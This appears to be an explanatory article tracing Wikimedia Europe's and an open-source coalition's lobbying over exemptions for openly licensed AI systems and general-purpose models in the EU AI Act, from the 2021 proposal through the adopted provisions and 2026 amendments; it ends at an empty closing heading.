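# Wikimedia Europe and the campaign for an open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

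## Wikimedia Europe, open-source AI and the making of the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online, a reference database on the EU. It places duties on those who supply or use AI, and these duties increase with the risk. During the negotiations, a group of organisations that share software, data or AI models freely asked lawmakers to exempt such work from some of the duties. The provisions that now do so are known as the open-source exemption. Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, is named on the group's letter of April 2023, Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023).

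Wikimedia Europe is an association of European Wikimedia affiliates, the separate organisations that support Wikipedia and its sister projects. In *Wikimedia Europe monitors access to free knowledge in Brussels*, its policy director, Dimitar Dimitrov (2025), describes the association's primary task as monitoring EU legislation that would affect free knowledge. The association also lobbies for changes, quite often by explaining to lawmakers that a rule drafted with large commercial platforms in mind could harm a collaborative project that sells nothing.

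The Wikimedia Foundation is a different body, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, and must comply when a law puts duties on the site's operator. In February 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act required online platforms to declare how many Europeans used them. Dimitrov (2023) told the movement's mailing list in *EU Policy Monitoring Report* that the Foundation had to produce Wikipedia's figure. Wikipedia was the only not-for-profit among the 18 platforms and search engines that had declared themselves "very large" by then.

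### The Wikipedia Test

Wikimedia's lobbyists now present their case to lawmakers as a test, under which a new law is not good if it makes it harder for Wikipedia or similar projects to exist. Dimitrov defines similar projects as those that are non-profit, community-led and free of advertising. Mallory Knodel proposed the idea at the Internet Governance Forum in 2023, and the Wikimedia Foundation then developed it. The Foundation's *The Wikipedia Test* argues that a bill that harms Wikipedia will in many cases also harm other community-led sites and open resources.

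Dimitrov gives the example of Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which requires very large platforms to wait 24 hours before they take down or restrict a post by a self-declared media provider. That rule may make sense on a commercial social network, but it would fail the test on Wikipedia, where volunteers moderate the content.

This is a one-sided lobbying tool. It covers how a rule would harm Wikipedia but leaves out the harms from which the rule might protect other people. It was created after the AI Act was proposed in 2021, though the team was already making similar arguments at the time.

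Wikipedia has a stake in AI models partly because its content feeds them. Text and data on the Wikimedia projects carry open licences, which allow most kinds of reuse for free, even commercial reuse, as Kranen notes in *Why every Wikimedian should be a toolmaker*. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German affiliate, has also converted the roughly 120 million data points in Wikidata into a format that language models can use more easily, according to Gizmodo's *Wikimedia Is Making Its Data AI-Friendly*. Wikimedia also needs models for its own work. Volunteers write bots against vandalism, and heise online's *For Support* reports that Wikimedia has promised in its AI strategy to use open AI models. A law that made such models scarcer would therefore affect Wikipedia through its tools, even if the law did not mention encyclopaedias.

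### Models, systems and the market

A model is a mathematical construct that generates outputs from input data. Training adjusts its parameters, which for a neural network are mostly its weights, until the outputs are good enough. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and knows the model's architecture can run or adapt it.

An AI system, such as a chatbot, is the model and surrounding software that people use. The European Commission treats an interface as a system component, so a model with an interface will usually be a system. The adopted Act's definitions, on the Commission's *Article 3* page, include "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" on its own. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many applications.

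Under recital 102 of the AI Act, an open-source licence lets other people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve software, data and models (European Union, 2024). Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and they guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. A licence still counts as open if it requires users to credit the original provider and redistribute the work under the same or comparable terms. Wikipedia's licence, Creative Commons BY-SA, sets much the same two conditions.

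Duties begin when an AI system or general-purpose model is placed on the market, or when an AI system is put into service. Placing on the market means first supplying the system or model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and supplying it for free can still count. Putting into service applies only to AI systems and means supplying one for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose, whether or not the activity is commercial.

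Suppose a volunteer trains a language model and uploads the weights to a public repository under an open licence. A company downloads them and builds a product that ranks job applicants, a use the Commission wanted to regulate strictly. A law that regulates systems would require the company to document and test the product and arrange human oversight, but would require nothing of the volunteer. If the law regulates models instead, the volunteer may have to do paperwork before the upload, for uses nobody has thought of yet, and may well decide not to release the model.

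There is still a decent argument for regulating the model. The company using it cannot see what went into the training, and some faults are easier to deal with at that stage. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the European Parliament reasoned this way in 2023, expecting early testing and documentation to catch problems such as language bias whatever the final application.

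### From the Commission's proposal to the Council's position

In 2021 the European Commission proposed rules for AI systems. The options in its *Explanatory Memorandum* ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It added a list of prohibited practices and some light transparency duties. A system's intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk, an approach the Commission took from product-safety law. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and pass a conformity assessment before selling them.

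Classifying AI by its intended purpose works for software that sorts asylum claims but is awkward for a language model, which has no particular purpose. Gstrein and colleagues point out that this makes general-purpose AI hard to fit into any risk category. The Commission's draft did not address general-purpose AI directly. In *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Creative Commons approved of the omission, arguing that the follow-on developers of high-risk systems would be covered anyway and that makers of general-purpose AI who wanted those developers' business had every incentive to cooperate.

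The proposal then went to the European Parliament and to the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit. According to the EU briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, the two have equal standing in the ordinary legislative procedure. In Parliament, a committee does the detailed work, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the report and steers it to a vote. Two committees shared the lead on the AI Act. The Italian social democrat Brando Benifei was rapporteur for Internal Market, and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache was rapporteur for Civil Liberties. Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in a trilogue to agree on one text. Campaigners who want a clause in the law therefore have a better chance if they reach the rapporteurs before the committees vote, because a clause that is in neither position is much harder to add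 later.

The Council acted first on general-purpose AI. Member states discussed a French compromise text on 17 May 2022, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that its new definition of these systems included those released as open-source software. The Czech presidency completed the text, which national ambassadors approved unanimously on 18 November and ministers adopted on 6 December, as the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) announced. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made general-purpose AI famous, between those two dates, after the Council had settled its rules.

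The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends for generally applicable functions such as translation or image recognition. The definition applied however the system reached the market, "including as open source software". Although the Council used the word "system", the rules under Article 4a also covered pre-trained models, including uploaded weights, whether or not the user would fine-tune them.

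Article 4b set out the duties. A general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission was to adapt these requirements through implementing acts (secondary legislation) within 18 months of the law entering into force. Providers would have to keep technical documentation available for ten years and give the makers of high-risk products the information they needed.

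Under Article 4c, a provider could avoid these obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in the accompanying instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider who learned of misuse then had to take all necessary and proportionate measures to stop it. A company that offers its model through a paid online service can close a customer's account, but a volunteer who has released a model file cannot recall the copies others have made. It is uncertain whether the Council's rules would have applied to an unpaid volunteer at all, since making something available on the market still presupposed a commercial activity.

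A week after the adoption, Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) argued that open-source developers have even less control than others over how people reuse their work. Broad duties could also leave AI development to a few well-resourced companies. Creative Commons wanted open-source developers to supply information that helps downstream users comply, but wanted no other regulation of open-source software. The Council's text already included a duty to share information, so the disagreement was about any further duties. Developers could not yet tell how extensive those would be, because the technical detail was left to later acts.

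In 2023, Parliament instead wrote requirements directly into its text for foundation models, its term for broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks. According to a comparison by the Council of the EU, these requirements would apply before a model became part of any system on the market.

### What the Brussels team wrote in 2021 and 2022

Wikimedia's policy staff in Brussels sent regular monitoring reports to a public mailing list. In April 2021, Dimitrov and a colleague, Anna, reviewed the draft's proposed bans, high-risk list and transparency duties. They thought the draft was well intentioned but could lead to either sensible general rules or "a bureaucratic hell for everyone". They promised to look very closely at AI in education. A month later they were still analysing the text and discussing what Wikimedia should take up. They also wanted to push for the public sector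 to use open-source AI, which has little to do with exempting anyone from the rules.

In January 2022, Dimi and Anna were trying to work out which obligations would apply to an anti-vandalism bot that Wikipedia's users write and maintain. Nobody sells such a bot, and it may have a dozen authors and no obvious provider, yet it could count as an AI system in service on one of the world's most visited websites. By the autumn, the team thought Wikimedia's own machine-learning tools fell outside the high-risk category, though the definitions might still change.

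These reports contain little about the AI Act, and none includes a request for an open-source exemption. The Mozilla Foundation acted sooner, arguing in November 2022 that the Act should not discourage open-source releases of general-purpose AI, in a brief summarised on the page for Open Future's *Mozilla position paper on AI Act and GPAI* (2022). The Wikimedia Foundation knew the people involved. Open Future's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) lists it with Creative Commons and GitHub among the participants in a workshop on AI and the commons, but attending a workshop does not amount to taking a position on a bill. The most likely reason Wikimedia said so little is that the AI proposal did not seem to threaten Wikipedia, while the Digital Services Act, which Parliament and the Council negotiated and adopted over the same two years, would clearly bind it.

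### The Cyber Resilience Act

The team's thinking on free software is much easier to follow in its work on the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, including tests and a period of updates. The Commission's draft had a carve-out for free and open-source software. Dimitrov welcomed it in February 2023 but objected that it was only in a recital and protected only software that people develop or supply "outside the course of a commercial activity". Most of the programmers and lawyers the team had spoken to thought this wording very problematic. Free software projects usually mix volunteers with contractors and businesses, and sometimes with a stranger who reports a bug for a bounty, so it is hard to say at what point such a project becomes commercial.

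Wikimedia tried to coordinate with the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) and OpenForum Europe. Dimi and Michele reported that by October 2023 it had a joint position with the FSFE and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. One sentence then in dispute would have made clear that merely hosting free software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market. Dimi and Michele also counted four EU files on software liability, including the AI Act, and feared that the rules would contradict one another. That autumn, in *Wikimedia Europe monitors access to free knowledge in Brussels*, an article for Dutch Wikimedians, Dimitrov asked what would happen to volunteers who contribute code and whether the Wikimedia Foundation would have to put more resources into bureaucracy.

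The adopted regulation kept the commercial criterion. Under recital 18, it covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity (European Union, 2024). The regulation also created a new legal role, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support such software over the long term without being its manufacturer (European Union, 2024). Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers.

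The AI Act uses the same phrase, "in the course of a commercial activity", in its definition of making available on the market, and leaves the same doubt about projects that are partly paid and partly voluntary. The comparison is limited, though, because a company can usually fix a security hole it finds in open source code but often cannot fix a bias in a model when it has only the weights. The cause of the bias may lie in training data that the company has never seen.

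## What the open-source coalition asked for in 2023, and what Wikimedia signed

The European Parliament's draft already included an open-source exemption when the coalition wrote to Parliament's negotiators in April 2023. The dispute was over whether the exemption should also cover general-purpose models.

### The exemption in the March draft

The coalition copied the wording of 23 March into a footnote to its letter, *AI Act open source exemption*, from Open Future, a European think tank that works on open knowledge. The drafters grouped openly licensed software, models and data as "Free and Open Source AI components". The Act would not apply to a component unless a provider placed it on the market or put it into service as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited one, or one with transparency duties, such as a chatbot or a deepfake generator. Developing a component in public or uploading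 it to an open repository would not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. Charging for it or selling technical support might be a commercial activity, though. The final sentence excluded general-purpose models from the exemption.

In the discussion under the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Jordan Maris says that he created the exemption. He is now a policy analyst at the Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and before that he spent three years as assistant to a Member of the European Parliament (FOSDEM, *Jordan Maris*, 2025). In his conference talk *Why Europe needs the OSAID* (2025), Maris described a young adviser who asked "what about open source?" as the negotiations were ending, before ChatGPT existed. Those two details are hard to reconcile, because ChatGPT came out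 in November 2022 and Parliament was still working on its text the following spring. Maris's earlier timeline, in *Open Source in EU policy* (2024), seems to place the exemption in early 2023, which fits the March draft better.

Maris was not alone in pressing this idea. Brookings (2022), published that August and linked in the coalition's letter, attacked the Council's plan to regulate open-source general-purpose AI. GitHub, the code-hosting company, gave Parliament recommendations for a tailored exemption, and its chief executive argued for one in Brussels, according to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. Amendments from Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had also mentioned open-source AI before the lead committees settled their text, according to Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023). Maris may well have proposed the clause,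 but the claim rests on his own word. He is hardly boasting, since he calls the question a terrible mistake and admits that the drafting was imprecise.

### The April letter

The coalition sent its letter on 14 April, twelve days before the committees were due to vote. It went to the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, and to two other members, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss. The eight signatories were GitHub and Hugging Face, companies whose platforms host code and AI models; EleutherAI and LAION, non-profit research groups that release models and training data; and Creative Commons, OpenForum Europe, Open Future and "Wikimedia".

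The signatories asked to delete only the final sentence, which said the exemption "should not apply to fundamental general purpose AI models". They accepted the other limits, under which anyone who deployed an open model commercially or provided a high-risk system built on one would still have duties. They wanted to protect the earlier step, when a non-profit or a university publishes a model for others to study and adapt.

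Their main example was EleutherAI, which releases language models for research and does not deploy them. In one project it had trained 16 models and published 154 versions of each, saved at successive stages of training, so that researchers could follow how a model changes as it learns. Article 28b of the draft required developers to register their models in an EU database. If the authorities treated every version as a separate model, EleutherAI would have to make 2,464 registrations, which the letter gave as "nearly 2500". That is a worst case, and a sensible regulator might have accepted 16 entries, one for each model. The signatories also expected EleutherAI to lose time to conformity assessment, which is a more ordinary complaint and probably a better one.

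It is unclear which Wikimedia body signed the letter, because both the letter and Open Future's announcement of it name only "Wikimedia". The name on the letter links to the Wikimedia Foundation's website, which makes the Foundation the likelier signatory. Dimitrov's workload in Brussels also points to the Foundation, since he did not include the AI Act among the three files he worked on most that autumn. Neither point is conclusive, because whoever laid out the letter may have linked to the best-known Wikimedia site, and Wikimedia Europe did sign a statement on the Act in October.

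### What Parliament adopted

The request failed. Parliament's lead committees adopted their report on 11 May, with 771 amendments, by Open Future's count, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, according to the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). The disputed sentence remained, at the end of Article 2(5e), but now referred to "foundation models".

Three recitals were friendlier to open source:

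- Recital 12a exempted open-source components that nobody supplies commercially, except in prohibited systems, high-risk systems and those with transparency duties.
- Under Recital 12b, developing components collaboratively or hosting them on an open repository was neither placing them on the market nor putting them into service.
- Recital 12c freed developers from any duty to help the companies that build on their components. It encouraged them to publish model cards, which describe a model's training, intended uses and limits.

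Article 28b conflicted with Recital 12b because it imposed duties on developers of foundation models even when they released the models under open licences. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) drew attention to the conflict on the day of the committee vote. Under Recital 12b, a volunteer who uploaded a model would not have placed it on the market, but they might still have had duties under Article 28b. Since recitals are not binding, a cautious developer could not have relied on 12b.

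Open Future also doubted that the exemption covered much. Almost all useful AI systems either contain a foundation model or interact with people, so the exemption might protect only components that do nothing by themselves. The duties in Article 28b were also vague, with the word "appropriate" occurring six times.

### The July position paper

On 26 July the coalition tried again with a longer paper for the trilogue, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. It is the best-known of the campaign's documents. The six signatories were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. All six had signed the April letter alongside Wikimedia, but no Wikimedia body signed this paper, which mentions Wikipedia only as an example of what open knowledge can produce.

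The signatories made five requests:

1. Define "AI component". Parliament had exempted open-source components without defining the term.
2. Make clear that developing open-source components together, and putting them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Support the proposed AI Office, a central EU body for the Act, and involve open-source developers in its work.
4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions under the Act's research exemption.
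5. Set requirements for foundation models in proportion to how people develop and use them.

The coalition's request about testing mostly concerned public demos. Open Future explained that Parliament had kept real-world testing out of the research exemption because civil society groups feared companies would run pilot projects on people and call them research. The coalition recognised the danger of a loophole but argued that an interactive demo lets people with few technical resources find a model's faults, which they could not do with only a file of weights.

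Most of the detailed criticism concerned Article 28b. The signatories considered the biggest obstacle to be the quality management system, a set of formal procedures for controlling an organisation's work. Setting one up normally requires a final product and staff who know both the law and the technology, and a typical volunteer project cannot afford such staff. The signatories also feared that the article would force developers to hire outside auditors. Developers would have to log the energy and other resources they used, although only the operator of a computing cluster can measure these accurately. The energy objection is the weakest, since a developer could ask the operator for the figures. Developers would also have to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI worked for nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal entity, and it is unclear who in such a group would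 have looked after the documentation.

The coalition proposed a tiered approach instead. Basic duties would apply to every foundation model put into service or made available on the market. The remaining duties would apply only to models that are on the market commercially, or that are in service and above a threshold that the AI Office would set and could revise. The table covers the parts of Article 28b that the paper cites by number.

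| Part of Article 28b | Duty | Coalition's objection | Who would have the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2a) | Assess and reduce risks, with independent experts | Cost of outside auditors | Both tiers |
| (2b) | Data governance | None | Both tiers |
| (2d) | Measure and log energy and resource use | Developers rarely control the computers | Upper tier |
| (2e) | Technical documentation | None | Both tiers |
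| (2f) | Quality management system | Needs a final product and expert staff | Upper tier |
| (3) | Keep documentation for ten years | Volunteer groups have nobody responsible | Upper tier |
| (4) | Extra duties for generative AI, including transparency about copyrighted training data | None | Both tiers |

The proposal is inconsistent about (2a). The signatories called outside auditors costly and, for many models, unnecessary, yet they kept all of (2a) in the basic tier and proposed no wording to remove the auditors. Perhaps they hoped the free scrutiny that open models attract would be enough, but they had warned that the clause might require paid specialists.

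A larger gap is that the basic duties begin only when someone puts a model into service or on the market, and the coalition also wanted the law to specify that uploading a component to a public repository is neither. If a model counts as a component, a developer who only uploads the weights would have no duties. Open Future (2023), in a note with the same title as the paper, stressed that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models. That is fair for models that someone deploys, but the proposal came very close to a full exemption for volunteers who only upload them.

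### From exemption to proportionate duties

In April 2023, the coalition wanted the Act to exempt open general-purpose models unless someone used them commercially or in a regulated system. But by July it accepted risk assessment and documentation requirements for any foundation model in service, whether or not it was sold.

The change first appears in Open Future's writing. On 2 May, in an article on a separate open letter from LAION, Open Future conceded that some risks of foundation models cannot be fully addressed in the final application and should be addressed during research and development. Nine days later, its analysis of the committee report gave a first outline of the two tiers. LAION was moving in a similar direction. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* warned that the new requirements could stifle open research, but its recommendations, as Open Future summarised them,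 included requirements in proportion to risk. LAION asked for exemptions from rules meant for closed models that companies offer as a service, and only "where appropriate".

Some of this was probably tactical. After Parliament's vote, neither side's position in the trilogue exempted open foundation models, and the Council's text expressly covered open-source general-purpose systems. An exemption would have been a new proposal, whereas the coalition could build its tiers out of Article 28b. Conviction seems to have played a part too. In its own post on the July paper, Creative Commons (2023) wrote that open development should not make the use of AI fully exempt, and acknowledged that open-source AI can make harmful uses accessible to more people. By December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, was listing Open Future with the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life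 Institute among the groups that firmly supported requirements for these models.

### The case for covering open models

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had helped to organise the best-known argument for regulating the original developers of AI models. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a general-purpose model can produce hate speech or repeat private information from its training data. These faults come from the data and design choices, so they persist when another company adapts the model. A law that covered only the final application would let the original developer profit without any responsibility. The group also wanted to remove the Council's exemption for providers who rule out high-risk uses in their instructions.

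The brief was mainly about large companies and, as Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted, had no separate treatment of open source. The two camps overlapped. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy director, helped lead the work on the brief, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Hugging Face signed the coalition's letter the same month.

The coalition answered that openness lets outsiders find such faults. Its example in July was Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into flattering illustrations and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an openly available model trained on LAION's public dataset, so a reporter could search the dataset and identify images that encouraged the behaviour. This is a good argument for publishing training data, but a much weaker one for models whose developers release only the weights. The reporter was also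 investigating an app that people were already using, while Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to look for such problems before release.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, was more worried about misuse. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems however providers release them, "including as open-source software". An outside body would assess each system, and providers would have to check their customers' identities and activities for as long as the system was in use. Brakel and Uuk worried, among other things, that such systems could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological or cyber weapons cheaply. Public scrutiny does little to prevent this, because it does not stop someone who has already downloaded a model. But a developer who publishes weights has no customers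 to check, so the Institute's rule would in practice have prevented the open release of any model it covered.

In *AIA Trilogue Topics*, Catelijne Muller and Maria Rebrean of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, feared that companies would claim the open-source label to escape the law, since nobody had yet defined open-source AI. They also thought an exemption could backfire on open-source developers, because a company building a high-risk system might find it very hard to make exempt components comply. If lawmakers wanted an exemption anyway, Muller and Rebrean said they should define it strictly, go through the Act's duties one by one, and keep a way to intervene when a risk became too great. The coalition agreed on the need for a strict definition, and its tiers were an attempt to sort the duties of Article 28b one by one. Its closest equivalent to a means of intervening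 was the AI Office's power to move the threshold.

In September another non-profit, The Future Society, proposed tiers based on a different principle. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) sorted general-purpose models by how general their capabilities were, using training computation as a rough measure. Cutting-edge models, which came from about ten providers at the time, would have all the duties. A second tier, with about 14 providers, would have some of them, and the more than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have fewer still. For comparison, the coalition estimated that several hundred open models met Parliament's definition of a foundation model.

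Most volunteer projects would have faced lighter duties under The Future Society's tiers, since they could not afford the computation that puts a model in the top tier. A large company with a cutting-edge model would have faced the full duties even if it gave the model away. Whether the coalition's scheme would have covered such a company depended on a threshold that the coalition left the AI Office to set.

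The Mozilla Foundation, which had signed the AI Now brief, later suggested a compromise. Every developer of a foundation model would have duties, but a small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open model could apply for a waiver from some of them. This would have helped small developers without exempting large ones, but it would have required an application each time.

### The October statement

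In October, Wikimedia Europe signed a statement under its full name, this time on training data. It joined Creative Commons and COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, in signing COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023), published just before a trilogue meeting on 24 October. Other organisations also signed, according to Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023).

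The signatories supported more transparency about the training data of regulated AI systems, copyrighted or not. They asked for lighter transparency duties, rather than an exemption, for smaller companies, non-commercial developers and models built with free and open-source software. Wikimedia Europe had reason to want both, because Wikipedia's text ends up in commercial models and Wikimedia prefers open models for its own tools.

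Much of the statement was about copyright. A 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, without rightsholders' permission. Rightsholders can opt out, except when the mining is for scientific research. The signatories wanted AI developers to keep benefiting from these rules, and COMMUNIA hoped that more transparency would show whether developers respected the opt-outs.

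The coalition welcomed a proposal to make developers disclose their copyright policies, but objected to any duty to list every item in the training data. It argued that such a list was impractical and unnecessary for checking compliance. It asked lawmakers to clarify what a "detailed summary" of the data should contain and wanted an independent body, such as the AI Office, to work out the process. The claim about compliance is doubtful, because a rightsholder can learn from a policy and a summary what a developer intended, but not whether the developer used a particular work after its owner had opted out.

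## How the final Act compares with each request

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The negotiators dropped Parliament's exemption for open-source "components". Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions in the adopted Act that give relief to open source. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt general-purpose AI models from some duties, and Article 25(4) gives relief to people who supply smaller parts of a high-risk system.

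### Open-source AI systems

Article 2(12) exempts openly licensed AI systems from the Act unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems or as systems that fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, and Article 50 sets out transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that this exemption "ultimately has little practical effect", because most of the Act's obligations fall on systems the exemption doesn't cover. The systems it does cover would have hardly any duties under the Act even without an open-source licence. The main duty is in Article 4, which originally required providers and organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package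 of amendments, reduced this to a duty to support staff in learning about AI.

The same package slightly narrowed the exemption by adding two bans to Article 5. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these bans unintentionally if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. An openly licensed image generator could therefore fall under the Act because it lacks those safeguards. Recital 12 of the package makes some allowance for open-source releases when it comes to correcting misuse afterwards.

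In 2022, Wikimedia's Brussels team asked which obligations would apply to a volunteer's anti-vandalism bot, and the exemption helps answer that question. An openly licensed bot that only detects and reverts vandalism is probably outside the Act. But if the bot also writes warnings to editors, its provider might have to make clear that a machine wrote them, because Article 50 covers systems meant to interact directly with people.

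### Open-source general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- (a) keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- (b) give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
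- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining;
- (d) publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the obligations in Article 53(1)(a) and (b). To qualify, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Article 54(6) also exempts providers of these models outside the EU from having to appoint a representative in the EU, who would keep the technical documentation available for ten years.

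The exemption leaves in place the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary. The lawmakers' reason, given on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, is that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. This is hard to dispute, since model weights do not come with a list of the works used to train the model.

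Models with systemic risk get neither exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must also notify the Commission, even if the model is open-source.

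Few volunteers will ever reach this tier, since training such a model costs tens of millions of euros by the European Commission's estimate. The tier matters more to large companies that publish the weights of their strongest models. They can test a model before release, but they will find it hard to report incidents or reduce risks in copies that other people run. Article 55 has no separate rule for this situation.

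### The five requests of July 2023

The July position paper's requests had mixed results.

| Request | Adopted provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Description in Recital 103, no definition in Article 3 | Partly met |
| Keep collaborative development and public repositories outside the Act | Recitals 89 and 103, Article 25(4) | Partly met, with less relief for general-purpose models |
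| Support the AI Office and involve open-source developers | Articles 64 and 67 | Office created, no reserved role for open source |
| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | Article 2(8) | Refused, though Article 2(6) may cover some research demos |
| Set proportionate requirements for foundation models | Articles 51, 53 and 55 | Largely met, with a different dividing line |

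The European Commission's *Recital 103* page describes components broadly, covering software and data, including general-purpose models, as well as an AI system's tools, services and processes. A definition in a recital is weaker than one in an article, but this matters less than it did in July 2023 because the main exemptions are now for systems and models rather than components.

On repositories, the coalition got much less than it wanted. Under Recital 103, making a component available on an open repository "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation". Developers therefore don't lose the exemptions, which exclude components that are sold or otherwise monetised, for that alone. But the recital leaves open whether uploading a model places it on the market, which Parliament's Recital 12b had ruled out. Recital 97 of the final Act lists direct download among the ways of placing a model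 on the market.

A volunteer can still argue that they placed nothing on the market because there was no commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act would have been a better model. In early 2024 Dimi and Michele quoted a clarification from its agreed text that supplying free software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. The AI Act has no equivalent sentence.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, those who publish tools, services, processes or components under an open licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. The Commission's *Recital 89* page also excludes general-purpose models from the exemption, and encourages developers of the exempt components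 to publish model cards and data sheets.

Article 53(2) frees the developer of an open general-purpose model from preparing information for companies that build on it. But if one of those companies builds a high-risk system, Article 25(4) appears to require a written agreement between the company and the developer. It is unclear how this would work when the company has only downloaded a file and the developer has never heard of the company. ALLAI warned in 2023 that companies might struggle to make exempt components comply, and here the difficulty also affects the developer.

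Article 64 provides for the AI Office, and Article 67 sets up an advisory forum for the Commission and the member states' AI board. The Commission appoints the forum's members from industry, start-ups, small companies, civil society and academia, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Open-source developers could qualify under several of these categories, but no seats are reserved for them. The EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies have permanent seats.

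The final Act did not grant the main part of the request about testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but the exemption still does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests separately, but it is meant for providers of high-risk systems who are preparing a product and have a formal testing plan, not for a student running a public demo. The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to more kinds of product but did not change Article 2(8).

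Researchers do have an exclusion in Article 2(6), taken from the Council's position, for systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. In July the Creative Commons paper, written with the rest of the coalition, expected the Council's wording to permit limited research demos. A model may not meet the "sole purpose" condition once it is online and anyone can use it for anything. Even then, most demos would not be high-risk, and their duties would mainly be those of Article 50. The refusal therefore probably harms researchers less than the coalition feared.

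The coalition's clearest success is the tiered system, in which all general-purpose models have basic duties and a subset has further ones, as the July paper proposed. Several burdens the coalition had objected to are also gone. Providers of general-purpose models don't need a quality management system, which the Act requires only for high-risk systems. Energy use is reported in the technical documentation, from which open models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt, and providers of other models may estimate it.

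The coalition, however, would have put commercial models in the upper tier. The Act reserves that tier for very powerful models, whether commercial or free, which is closer to The Future Society's plan. Lawmakers also wrote the initial threshold into the Act instead of leaving it to the AI Office, though the Commission can change it through delegated acts.

The Act's basic tier is also lighter than the one the coalition had offered to accept. Article 53 does not require the risk assessment or data governance that the July paper kept in its basic tier, and it also exempts open models from the technical documentation.

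### The April letter and the October statement

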